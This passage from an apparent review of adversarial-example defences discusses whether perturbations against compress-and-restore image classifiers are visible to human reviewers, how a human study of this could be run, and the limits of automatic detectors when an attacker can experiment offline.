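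Even if the patterns are obvious, they come from only one attack. A better attack might find a smaller or less noticeable perturbation, so the doubts about the BPDA and EOT tests apply here too. An attacker could also add a penalty for cross-shaped patterns, much as He and colleagues did for the detector's score.

When Räber and colleagues attacked the realistic codec CRDR, however, the perturbations mostly followed object edges, and the attack could not easily spread noise evenly over the picture. With high realism, the attack could also change the texture the codec generates, yet the reconstructions still looked realistic. A reviewer who saw only the reconstruction might therefore have no reason to suspect an attack.

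This finding also rests on example images, not a reported test on viewers. In the published examples, the researchers multiplied the input perturbation by ten to make it easier to see. The two results are compatible because the defences differ and Räber and colleagues capped every change at 8/255. They show that forcing an attacker to work through a restorer doesn't always produce an obvious pattern.

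A proper test would show people clean and attacked images in random order and ask which ones had been altered. It would use the strongest available attack on each defence and include attacks on an undefended classifier for comparison. One version of the test would show the images as uploaded and another would show them after restoration, since restoration may hide signs of the attack.

### When nobody looks at the images

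If no human reviews the inputs, an attacker has no reason to keep the perturbation hard to see and can use a larger one. Robust accuracy at 8/255 then overstates how well a defence would work. Both *(Compress and Restore)N* and high-realism CRDR were much less accurate at 16/255 than at 8/255.

An automatic detector could replace the reviewer, but its alarms help only if someone or something acts on them. Xu and colleagues suggest that a drone could return to base, or that the operator of an online classifier could block a suspicious client. Their detector also flagged 20–25% of failed adversarial examples, so an operator might notice an attacker who was still experimenting. On CIFAR-10, a client who submitted 100 failed examples would trigger about 22 alarms on average, compared with five for 100 clean images. But an attacker with a copy of the whole system could experiment offline and submit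 only an image that the detector had already accepted.
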